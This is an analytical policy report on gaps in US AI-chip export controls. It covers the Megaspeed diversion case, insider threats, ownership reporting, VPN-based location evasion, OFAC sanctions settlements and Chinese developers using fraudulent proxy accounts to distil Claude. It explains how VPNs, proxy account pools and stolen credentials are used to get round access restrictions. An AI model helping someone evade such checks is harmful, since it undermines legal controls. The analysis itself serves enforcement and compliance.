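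The most revealing entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. They list $3.6 billion in deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A customer that deposits that much and reserves capacity for years begins to look like the party the chips were bought for, regardless of who owns them. Alibaba called a New York Times account of the relationship "groundless", according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

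Whether the sales were legal depends on facts that are not public. If Tan really owns Megaspeed and the chips stayed in Southeast Asian data centres, most of the sales were probably lawful at the time, even if Alibaba rented the capacity. That conclusion is subject to the dispute over chips supplied "for" a Chinese company. If Tan held Megaspeed for a Chinese parent company, sellers have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the chips are. If chips went on to China, someone reexported them illegally, almost regardless of who owns Megaspeed.

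The evidence for that last possibility is that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Even 20,000 missing chips would be about 15 per cent of the total. The unseen chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed told reporters that it had cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

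The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's investigation to 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singapore police and interviewed Huang. Yet when the New York Times investigation appeared in October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. The denial doesn't contradict the listing, since a company under investigation is worth avoiding even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But a server builder that relied on the denial would have missed the more useful fact that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

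The same month, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate Megaspeed's ownership, which it had already been doing for a year. Keeping such investigations secret is a problem for a system that relies on sellers' knowledge. A public warning would have alerted every seller to stop, but it would also have given Megaspeed a chance to hide anything it had to hide.

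BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, four other Megaspeed companies and Apex on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not assert that any diversion had happened. Sellers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

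The listing may not cover all of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, count seven overseas subsidiaries in the company's 2024 accounts, and BIS appears to have named four. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically restrict the others. Chips already installed also stay in place, though Liang notes that spare parts may become harder to get.

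Singapore is investigating separately and only under its own laws, and breaking an American licence rule is not in itself a crime there. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the police had questioned Huang and released her because there was no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). BIS has tried to change countries' incentives by warning in the November rule that those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

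### Reporting beneficial owners to the Treasury

The Corporate Transparency Act briefly gave the United States a system for recording who was behind most small American companies. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began collecting the names of their beneficial owners on 1 January 2024 and expected about 32 million companies to file in the first year. Businesses challenged the law in several courts, and judges suspended and revived the filing deadline more than once.

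On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against American citizens or American companies. Later that month FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted them from reporting. Only companies formed under foreign law that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and even they need not name owners who are US persons. FinCEN planned to issue a final rule in 2025 but did not. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, so the legal power to require reports from American companies survives, but FinCEN does not appear to have used it since.

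The result resembles that of the US-person definition for cloud customers. A Cayman Islands company that registers in Texas has to tell FinCEN who owns it. If the same company sets up a Texas subsidiary instead, the subsidiary doesn't have to report anything. Many states, including Delaware, do not ask for owners' names when a company forms, so there may be no government record of who owns it.

The exemption's effect on chip sales is less clear than its critics suggest. Law enforcement could use FinCEN's database, and banks could with the customer's consent, but chip distributors and cloud providers never had access. In the two cases with American buyers, a truthful report would have revealed little. Janford's would have named Ho and Li, who both lived in the United States, and Hao Global's name already included part of its owner's. The people in these schemes concealed where the chips were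 going, which ownership reports do not cover.

The database would have been more useful once an investigator had identified one front company. The investigator could then have searched for every other company with the same owner, in minutes and without alerting anyone. Now the investigator has to know that each company exists and then obtain bank records or a subpoena for it. A smuggler could have filed a false name to avoid this, but lying to FinCEN would itself have been a crime, and easier to prove than a conspiracy spanning three countries.

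### Why detected cases are a poor sample

The Justice Department counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, in schemes worth billions of dollars in total. The count covers only schemes that investigators found and prosecutors chose to charge. It omits fronts that went undetected and those whose organisers live in China, where American prosecutors can do little.

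Estimates of physical diversion depend heavily on the method used. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade records, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The Supermicro indictment alleges diversions worth 38 times as much in a few weeks. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the total, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Smugglers who hide servers in unmarked boxes are also unlikely to describe them accurately on customs forms.

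The cases also reached the public slowly, and in most of them officials have not explained what first drew their attention.

| Case | What changed hands | Conduct began | Public charge or settlement | Known about its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor (alleged) | Chips | September 2023 | November 2025 | Agents stopped two shipments |
| Hao Global | Chips | October 2024 | December 2025 | Not disclosed |
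| Supermicro servers (alleged) | Servers | 2024 | March 2026 | Cameras filmed dummy servers |
| Cadence | Chip design tools | 2015 | July 2025 | BIS subpoena in 2021 |
| GVA Capital | Investment management | April 2018 | June 2025 | OFAC subpoena in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Software and services | July 2012 | April 2023 | Microsoft reported itself |

The American fronts in the table show that American registration was no obstacle to the people who used it. They are not evidence that American customers are riskier than foreign ones, because fronts in the United States are easier to prosecute. Prosecutors can arrest someone in Tampa, and the evidence is in English and can be subpoenaed. A similar operation in Kuala Lumpur might never lead to an indictment.

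None of the chip prosecutions concerns rented compute. Until November 2026 most renting was legal, so there was little to prosecute. Renting creates no customs record and no warehouse to inspect. A customer who gives a false name or location leaves traces mainly in the provider's logs and billing records. The closest case is Microsoft's, which became public because the company reviewed its own sales and reported what it found. Providers that don't review their sales, or that buy and sell through several layers of resellers, will have nothing to report.

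Prosecutions under § 744.24 may follow. The fastest case in the table took fourteen months from the first conduct to a public announcement. At that pace, the first § 744.24 prosecution would become public in early 2028.

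## Employees, contractors and insiders at exempt companies

A company can tell the truth about its registration, owners and headquarters, pass every check, and still give a login to someone the cloud provider would have refused. Providers sign contracts with companies, and each company decides which employees and contractors may use its account. The provider usually sees only the user names the customer has created. It cannot tell whether a user name belongs to an engineer in Seattle, a contractor in Hyderabad or somebody who got the job under a stolen name.

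The EAR's deemed export rule covers sharing know-how with foreign individuals in the United States, but it has little effect on who may use a chip.

### Using a chip and learning how to make one

The rule applies to releases of source code or "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one orally or in writing. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", mainly refugees and people with asylum, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

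Running a program on a rented chip does not meet that description. The engineer also receives software to run the chip, but most of it is object code, the machine-readable form, which the rule excludes. Training the engineer comes closer. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from a national laboratory at Stanford, counts hands-on training as a release if it involves "use" technology for controlled equipment. But the EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has generally read the list as requiring all six. Showing a new colleague how to submit a job covers only operation.

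The same logic applies to passwords. Someone who shares a password, knowing that it will release controlled technology, needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself. Sharing a password to a folder of chip blueprints can therefore require a licence, but sharing one to a system with 10,000 chips does not, as long as the system holds no controlled designs.

For advanced AI chips, BIS went further and exempted all deemed exports. The licence requirements for the chips and for related software and technology "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports", according to eCFR's *Regional stability*, the official online text of § 742.6 as of June 2026. A Chinese citizen working for Nvidia in California could therefore study an advanced chip's design files without a licence, though Nvidia would need one to email the same files to Shanghai. The November 2026 rule amended this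 section, but BIS did not mention deemed exports in its summary of the changes.

BIS probably made this exemption because American chip designers employ many Chinese engineers. The same section is stricter about manufacturing, and requires a licence to release the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a new design used in the most advanced chips, to people from China and certain other countries. A general licence covers some of them. Even under this stricter rule, an engineer born in Wuhan who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

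### A Chinese citizen in Seattle and an American in Beijing

The rules on compute depend on a person's employer. They therefore treat a Chinese citizen who trains models on a work visa for an American company in Seattle differently from a US citizen who does similar work for a Chinese company in Beijing. If the rules were based on what individuals of each nationality might do, the Chinese engineer would face more restrictions.

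| Activity | Chinese citizen at the Seattle company | US citizen at the Beijing company |
|---|---|---|
| Using 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No licence | No licence |
| Using 1,000 H100s in Japan | No licence | Chip supplier needs a licence if it knows of the use |
| Reading an advanced chip's design | No licence under the chip rules | Licence needed to send it to Beijing |
| Learning gate-all-around manufacturing | Licence needed, with some exceptions | Licence needed to send it to Beijing |
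| Helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips | Restricted as a person in the United States | Restricted as a US citizen |

The last row comes from limits that BIS placed on US persons in October 2022. Americans need a licence to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even if no American product is involved, and working for a factory counts as support. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) exempted individuals from these limits if they work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority. An American engineer might therefore need a licence to work for an advanced chip factory in Shanghai, but not to do similar work there for a Dutch equipment maker.

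The limits on AI work are narrower. In May 2025 BIS warned that US persons may need a licence to help train a model for a Chinese company if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans don't need one to improve a shopping app's chatbot in Beijing.

Treating the employer as the user usually makes sense, because employees normally work for the company that pays them. It causes problems when people secretly work for someone else as well.

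### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and later founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

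The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts. The ruling cut the theoretical maximum sentence from 175 years in prison (15 for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count) to 70.

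The judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that by October Ding was appealing his remaining convictions.

That month the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing investment firm) and three of MiraclePlus's investment vehicles. China Money Network still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, wrote that the theft was apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms, which is closer to the part of the verdict that still stands. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. OFAC did not block the entities' property, so the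 sanctions do not appear to stop a cloud provider from renting chips to Ding's company.

Ding's case shows that an employee with ordinary access can take knowledge that would help a rival build a better data centre, and can go on collecting it for almost a year. It is poor evidence that an insider could let a rival use Google's computing power, because prosecutors did not accuse Ding of running other people's programs on Google's chips.

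### North Korean workers with American names

Ding worked at Google under his real identity, but North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. US officials believe the wages help to fund its weapons programmes.

Christina Chapman, a US citizen, ran a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. Employers sent laptops there for people they believed were new American staff, and Chapman kept the machines connected so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The US Department of Justice counted 68 stolen identities and 309 deceived American businesses, including an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

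The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per business, which looks like salaries collected from four or five employers for each stolen identity. The case shows that hundreds of companies could hire a North Korean while their records showed an American. Any of them that rented AI chips could have given such a worker a login without the provider noticing. But the prosecution concerned wages and identity theft, and did not establish that anyone used an employer's AI chips.

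In June 2025, federal prosecutors alleged that a worker in a similar scheme had accessed more sensitive information, namely export-controlled military files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

Insiders have also misused computers directly, but the known examples do not involve foreigners at American companies, and a rule against hiring foreigners would not have kept out the people responsible. In 2018, staff at Russia's nuclear weapons centre in the closed town of Sarov tried to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers, and the authorities arrested several of them. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

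Small-scale misuse is easy to hide. At Amazon's 2024 list price, one server with eight H100s costs about $4,700 for a weekend, which could easily pass as an experiment. Running 95 of those servers, enough to cross the threshold in § 744.24, would cost about $6.7 million over 30 days. A company that owns its chips gets no such bill, but other teams would probably notice so many chips in use.

### What employers may ask

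US law forbids much of what a company might do after the Ding case to keep Chinese citizens away from its largest clusters. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, including against people on temporary visas.

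While trying to comply with export law, General Motors combined its export compliance check with its check on whether new employees could legally work, and it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. Permanent residents are exempt from the deemed export rule, so GM had no need to treat them differently. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 in a settlement with the Justice Department.

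Employers have more freedom with people on temporary visas, whom the immigration statute does not protect from citizenship discrimination. A company can usually refuse to sponsor visas at all, but if it sponsors Indian engineers and turns away equally qualified Chinese ones, it risks a national origin discrimination claim.

The immigration statute also allows citizenship requirements that another law, a regulation or a government contract imposes. That exception would help an employer little, because BIS does not require a licence for a Chinese employee to use AI chips. The statute covers hiring and firing, so it probably does not cover decisions about which computers an employee may use. Title VII also covers working conditions, and an employer that withheld access from staff of Chinese descent would face a claim under it.

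### Suspecting people by origin

There are reasons beyond prejudice to pay attention to nationality. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure an engineer's relatives in China. Chinese authorities also recruit openly. Ding applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government and told investors about national policies favouring AI. An American without ties to China is less exposed to such pressure.

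Even so, nationality is a poor way to identify individual thieves. Suppose a company has 10,000 engineers, of whom 1,000 are Chinese citizens, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese citizens would steal secrets, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. Nobody knows the real rates, and the tenfold difference is deliberately generous to screening. The company should expect about one thief among the Chinese engineers and 0.9 among the others. Excluding every Chinese citizen would prevent a little over half of the thefts but punish about 999 innocent people, and the company would still need to watch the other 9,000 engineers.

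Brian Raymond and Hon Ning Ho, two of the defendants in the alleged Florida chip-smuggling scheme, are US citizens, and so is Chapman. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports on a man working in Arizona who conspired to steal semiconductor design data. These examples show that American or Israeli citizenship is weak evidence of innocence, though they cannot show which nationality is riskier.

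The United States has already tried a campaign focused on one country, the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 148 defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, and many other cases were still open. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

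Yu Xie and colleagues then surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. But departures matter for the controls as well as for the scientists, because licence requirements cannot stop a scientist who moves to Beijing from using their skills there.

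### Checks on conduct

A company can look at what people do instead of their nationality. Ding was setting up a company while he worked at Google, so a rule requiring everyone in sensitive jobs to disclose outside positions would have given Google grounds to act, although he could have lied. Google could also look for unusual file copying by anyone. Badge records were less helpful because, according to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

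An employer can meet each new remote worker once, check their face against their identity document and hand over the laptop in person. Chapman's scheme would have been much harder if employers had not mailed laptops to a house they had never visited. Remote interviews are a weaker check. KnowBe4, a Florida security company, hired a North Korean for its AI team in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, because he used a real American's identity. Its security staff caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and isolated the machine in about 25 minutes.

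The equivalent for compute is to tie each large job to a named project and have a second person approve it. A cloud provider can do a simpler version by asking the customer to name the person responsible for a large cluster and telling that person about unexpected use. The provider doesn't need to check passports or see the customer's files to do this.

A citizenship check can even take the place of a better one. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, under the supervision of Americans known as digital escorts. The escorts had the required citizenship and security clearances, but often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for that work.

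None of these internal checks works well if the people in charge are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

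## VPNs, false locations and borrowed accounts

A cloud provider that cannot rely on its customer's management can still check where users appear to log in from. Every login comes from an internet address, which usually indicates a country, and OFAC has penalised several online businesses for ignoring this information. But people can easily hide their location, and the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on where the customer's headquarters and parent are, not on where its staff log in.

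### What an internet address reveals

An internet protocol (IP) address is the number networks use to deliver data to the right connection. Regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to telecoms companies and other organisations, and commercial databases record the country, and often the city, that each block serves. When someone in Lyon opens a cloud account from home, the provider sees an address belonging to a French telecoms company and can infer, usually correctly, that the customer is in France.

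However, the address belongs to the machine that opened the connection, which may not be the customer's. A virtual private network (VPN) carries a user's traffic over an encrypted link to a VPN company's server, which passes it on under its own address. A proxy does much the same for selected traffic, such as one program's requests. A user can also rent an ordinary server in Frankfurt, control it from anywhere, and connect onwards from there. The database would correctly place the Frankfurt address in Germany even if the user were in Tehran.

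Providers can buy lists of IP addresses that belong to VPN companies and data centres, and check logins from them more closely. The lists are always somewhat out of date, and some proxy networks send traffic through ordinary household connections, which makes it hard to tell from real customers' traffic. Employers often require staff to use a VPN for security, so a VPN login is weak evidence that anyone is hiding something, and a cloud provider that blocked every VPN would lose many legitimate customers.

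### Where the chip is, where the user is and whom the user works for

Arguments about "location" often mix up these facts. In the cases below, the rentals exceed the threshold in § 744.24, BIS's remote access control, and use newly shipped chips. The supplier is assumed to know who the customer is.

| User | Chips | User's real location | Customer | Licence under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer on a business trip | Japan | Shanghai | French company | No |
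| Tencent engineer posted abroad | Japan | Singapore | Tencent | Yes |
| Tencent engineer using a German VPN | Japan | Shenzhen | Tencent | Yes |
| Tencent engineer | Virginia | Shenzhen | Tencent | No |

The German VPN does not change the result, because the supplier needs a licence to serve Tencent wherever Tencent's engineers appear to be. Location checks built into chips would not help either, because they would show where the chip is, not who is using it.

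The location of a customer's logins is still useful evidence. If a customer calls itself a Singapore logistics firm and every login comes from Shenzhen, the provider has good reason to ask who its parent is. A VPN hides that warning sign, which also makes it harder to prove that the supplier had the "knowledge" that § 744.24 requires. The company that ships the chips seldom has login records. The data centre operator may have them, and it is the party that needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. BIS could argue that an operator that kept such records and chose not to look at them had consciously disregarded the facts, though an operator that never thought to look would have a better defence.

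Other rules depend on the user's location. American embargoes on Iran, Cuba and North Korea cover services to people there, so an Iranian address is direct evidence of a violation. No comparable embargo covers China, so a login from Shanghai is not in itself a sanctions problem.

Under BIS's January 2026 policy on chips bound for China and Macau, a licence applicant must list remote users "located in" eight places, including China, Iran and Russia, as well as those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them (Federal Register, 2026). A VPN could keep an individual in Russia off an honestly compiled list, but it would not hide the Russian parent of a company whose ownership the applicant had checked.

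### OFAC's cases against online businesses

The best record of how regulators judge location evidence comes from cases against cryptocurrency companies. Like cloud providers, these companies open accounts online for customers around the world whom they rarely meet. OFAC settled the cases as "apparent violations", so no court tested its account of them.

In several cases the company already had the information it needed. OFAC (2020) found that BitGo, a Californian digital wallet company, recorded users' IP addresses for login security but never checked them for sanctions purposes. Until April 2018, customers could open an account with a name and an email address. After that, BitGo asked which country they were in and generally accepted the answer. Cloud providers that collect only an email address and a payment method are in a similar position.

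BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, checked the merchants but not the people buying from them. It sometimes received those buyers' names and postal addresses, and from November 2017 it also received their IP addresses, according to OFAC (2021). A cloud provider would make the same mistake if it checked a reseller and ignored what it knew about the reseller's customers.

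Bittrex paid an outside company for sanctions screening, but until October 2017 that company only checked names against OFAC's and other lists. Customers who presented Iranian passports, or wrote that they lived in Iran, passed because their names were not listed. OFAC (2022) counted 1,730 accounts in embargoed places and noted that Bittrex found the gap only after receiving a subpoena.

Two other exchanges had gaps in when they checked customers. Kraken checked IP addresses when a customer opened an account but not later, so people who signed up elsewhere could trade from Iran (OFAC, 2022). Poloniex began checking new customers in May 2015 but did not check existing ones, including people who had already given an address in an embargoed country. It also began monitoring logins that month and closed some accounts, but it did not start blocking IP addresses from embargoed countries until June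 2017 (OFAC, 2023).

CoinList's filter checked the country a customer chose but didn't compare it with the street address on the same form. It missed 89 customers who gave addresses in Crimea, which was under embargo. Nearly all of them had chosen "Russia" as their country. OFAC (2023) held that CoinList had reason to know where they lived.

Binance's screening failure was deliberate. OFAC (2023) found that the exchange let people trade from an embargoed country's IP address if their identity documents were from another country. Someone who failed the identity check could get back in by using a VPN. Binance also wanted to keep its American traders while appearing to exclude them, and in 2019 its chief executive asked for a notice that would tell them what to do, "including using a VPN, without explicitly stating it".

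Two more companies settled in 2025. Exodus, an American maker of wallet software, paid $3,103,360 over 254 apparent violations, according to OFAC (2025). Its customer service staff had helped users in Iran reach other companies' exchanges. On 12 occasions they explained that the exchanges barred Iranians because of American law, then recommended a VPN anyway, which OFAC judged wilful and reckless. The law firm Willkie (2025) reported that ShapeShift, an exchange that has since closed, paid $750,000 over more than 17,000 transactions for users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. ShapeShift had its users' IP addresses but did not screen them. Its Swiss registration did not protect it, and its headquarters were in Colorado.

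The penalties depended only loosely on how much money moved.

| Company | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | Settlement | Settlement as multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | 183 | $9,128 | $98,830 | 10.8 |
| BitPay | 2,102 | $129,000 | $507,375 | 3.9 |
| Binance | 1,667,153 | $706 million | $968.6 million | 1.4 |
| CoinList | 989 | $1.25 million | $1.21 million | 0.96 |
| Poloniex | 65,942 | $15.3 million | $7.59 million | 0.50 |
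| Kraken | 826 | $1.68 million | $362,159 | 0.22 |
| Bittrex | 116,421 | $263 million | $24.3 million | 0.09 |

OFAC's method explains much of the difference in size between these settlements. If a company did not report itself and the case is not egregious, the starting figure comes from a schedule that sets an amount for each transaction. BitGo's starting figure was $183,000, or $1,000 for each of 183 transactions that averaged about $50. For a company that reports itself, as Kraken did, the starting figure is half the value of the transactions. For an egregious case that the company did not report, it is the legal maximum, which for Binance was about $592 billion. OFAC then reduces the figure for cooperation, company size and corrective steps. Payments to the Justice Department covered all but $70 million of Binance's settlement.

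A cloud provider with thousands of small accounts could be in a similar position. A few hundred rentals to users in Iran, at a few dollars each, would earn it almost nothing but could still lead to a six-figure penalty.

### What OFAC treated as an adequate check

OFAC says no single compliance programme suits every business. It lists companies' fixes as reasons for a lower penalty but doesn't promise that the same fixes will be enough next time. Still, the fixes it has credited are similar from case to case. The companies began blocking connections from embargoed places each time a user logged in, and several rechecked their old accounts. They also began comparing what customers told them with what they already knew. Poloniex froze accounts until identity checks were complete, and CoinList bought tools to detect VPNs. BitPay required photo identification and a selfie from buyers paying $3,000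 or more, so most small purchases didn't need the check. The law firm DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) concludes from the Exodus and ShapeShift cases that companies benefit from having sanctions controls in their products and customer support from launch.

It is harder to decide what to do when the evidence conflicts. Binance accepted customers whose papers looked acceptable even when their addresses did not, and OFAC counted that against it. The cautious alternative is to refuse anyone whose papers or address point to an embargoed country. This is safe for the company but unfair to some customers, because someone with an Iranian passport may have lived in Berlin for twenty years. In December 2018 the workplace messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it had linked to Iran and other embargoed countries, some of whom had only visited. It apologised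 and said that in future it would block access only while a user was in such a country.

The cases also make address checks look more effective than they are. OFAC could count the Iranian users of Kraken and Bittrex because their addresses or documents showed Iran. Anyone who used a VPN and gave convincing documents from another country would probably be missing from the totals. The settlements show that ignoring available evidence is expensive, but not how many determined users a good address check would stop. OFAC seems to accept this limit, because the companies it treated most severely over VPNs had encouraged customers to use them.

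### Anthropic's ownership rule and the proxy accounts

AI developers face a similar problem when they sell access to models. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, without renting chips or controlling what runs on them. Anthropic, an American company, does not offer its Claude models in China, but until 2025 some Chinese companies used them through subsidiaries elsewhere.

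In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude organisations that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisations operate. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is Anthropic's own policy, and it excludes customers that American law does not. A Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company can rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, but it cannot buy Claude under these terms. The ownership threshold is slightly looser than OFAC's because it does not cover a company that is exactly half Chinese-owned, though Anthropic's terms also refer more generally to control.

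Five months later Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around its restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

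The developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to models through a large pool of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy office worker could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it described as the most common routes for fraudulent users.

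Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these developers and supports chip controls, and only it has the full logs. But its account is specific. It relied on linked IP addresses and on other data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek were reaching its models through third-party routers that hid their origin. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest, but it had different logs to examine.

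This evidence shows that Chinese developers can get bulk access to an American online service from a country where it is not sold. It also suggests that checking accounts one at a time works poorly against a reseller that creates accounts faster than the company closes them. Patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of users asking similar questions at the same hours, were more useful. A cloud provider could look for the same patterns in rented compute without reading customers' files, because it already has payment records and knows when each account starts and stops its chips.

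### What changes when the account rents chips

Distillation is easy to do through false accounts because the questions do not depend on each other, so a customer can spread them across 24,000 accounts as easily as send them through one. A large training run is much harder to divide this way.

Someone could reach the § 744.24 threshold with 95 false accounts, each renting one server with eight H100s. That is far fewer than 24,000 accounts, but at Amazon's 2024 list price each would cost about $70,000 a month. Large cloud companies usually limit how many powerful chips a new customer can use until staff approve more. An unknown customer who asks for that much and pays with a prepaid card will probably hear from the provider's fraud team. The 95 servers would also lack the fast links that a provider sets up inside a single customer's cluster, so false accounts are a more realistic threat for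 work that divides easily than for training a frontier model.

Identity checks at sign-up don't stop people from using borrowed or stolen accounts, because the person who signed up was genuine. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had used customers' stolen credentials to reach AI models on its cloud and had resold the access. It later named defendants in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. Most victims of theft would soon notice heavy use on their bills. The security firm Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. But someone who willingly lends an account and passes the bill on to the user has no reason to complain.

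A contract for thousands of chips leaves many more traces. The customer for the Osaka cluster reportedly agreed to pay $406 million over three years. A supplier would normally check that such a customer could pay, negotiate terms with its lawyers and receive large transfers from its bank account. The two companies' engineers would also deal with each other for months, because chips fail regularly in clusters of this size and the companies have to agree on repairs. A VPN hides none of this, so a buyer that wanted to conceal its identity would need a front company with plausible staff and money, which is slower and more expensive to set up than a false account.

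The reported rentals fit this pattern. Newspapers linked INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance to particular clusters through documents and people who knew about the deals, without needing to trace a login. This is only somewhat encouraging for enforcement, because renting was generally legal at the time and the companies had less reason to hide. Customers who need to hide in 2027 will probably be more careful.

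Resellers are difficult to screen because one large contract can cover thousands of small accounts. The provider deals with one customer that has a real office and a good payment record, but that customer may serve users whom nobody has identified. The proxy networks resold access to Anthropic's services without permission, whereas cloud resellers routinely resell access lawfully. OFAC's case against BitPay gives the provider reason to use whatever information it already receives about a reseller's customers, but it does not settle whether the provider must demand records that only the reseller has.

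## Whether the gaps matter for risks from frontier models

A customer who gets through one of these gaps obtains computing power that American officials meant to deny it. Whether anyone is less safe as a result depends on what the customer can do with that power, and on what it could have done without it. BIS wants its November 2026 rule to make it harder for companies based in China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. As an argument about safety, this relies on five claims:

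1. A dangerous frontier model takes a very large amount of compute to train.
2. The companies that the rules restrict cannot get that compute in other ways.
3. The gaps supply it in volume.
4. The resulting model adds to the risk from models that exist anyway.
5. Keeping foreign customers out reduces that risk.

The claim about volume is the best supported, at least for the period before November 2026. The other claims depend heavily on which danger is meant.

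### What a site at the threshold could train

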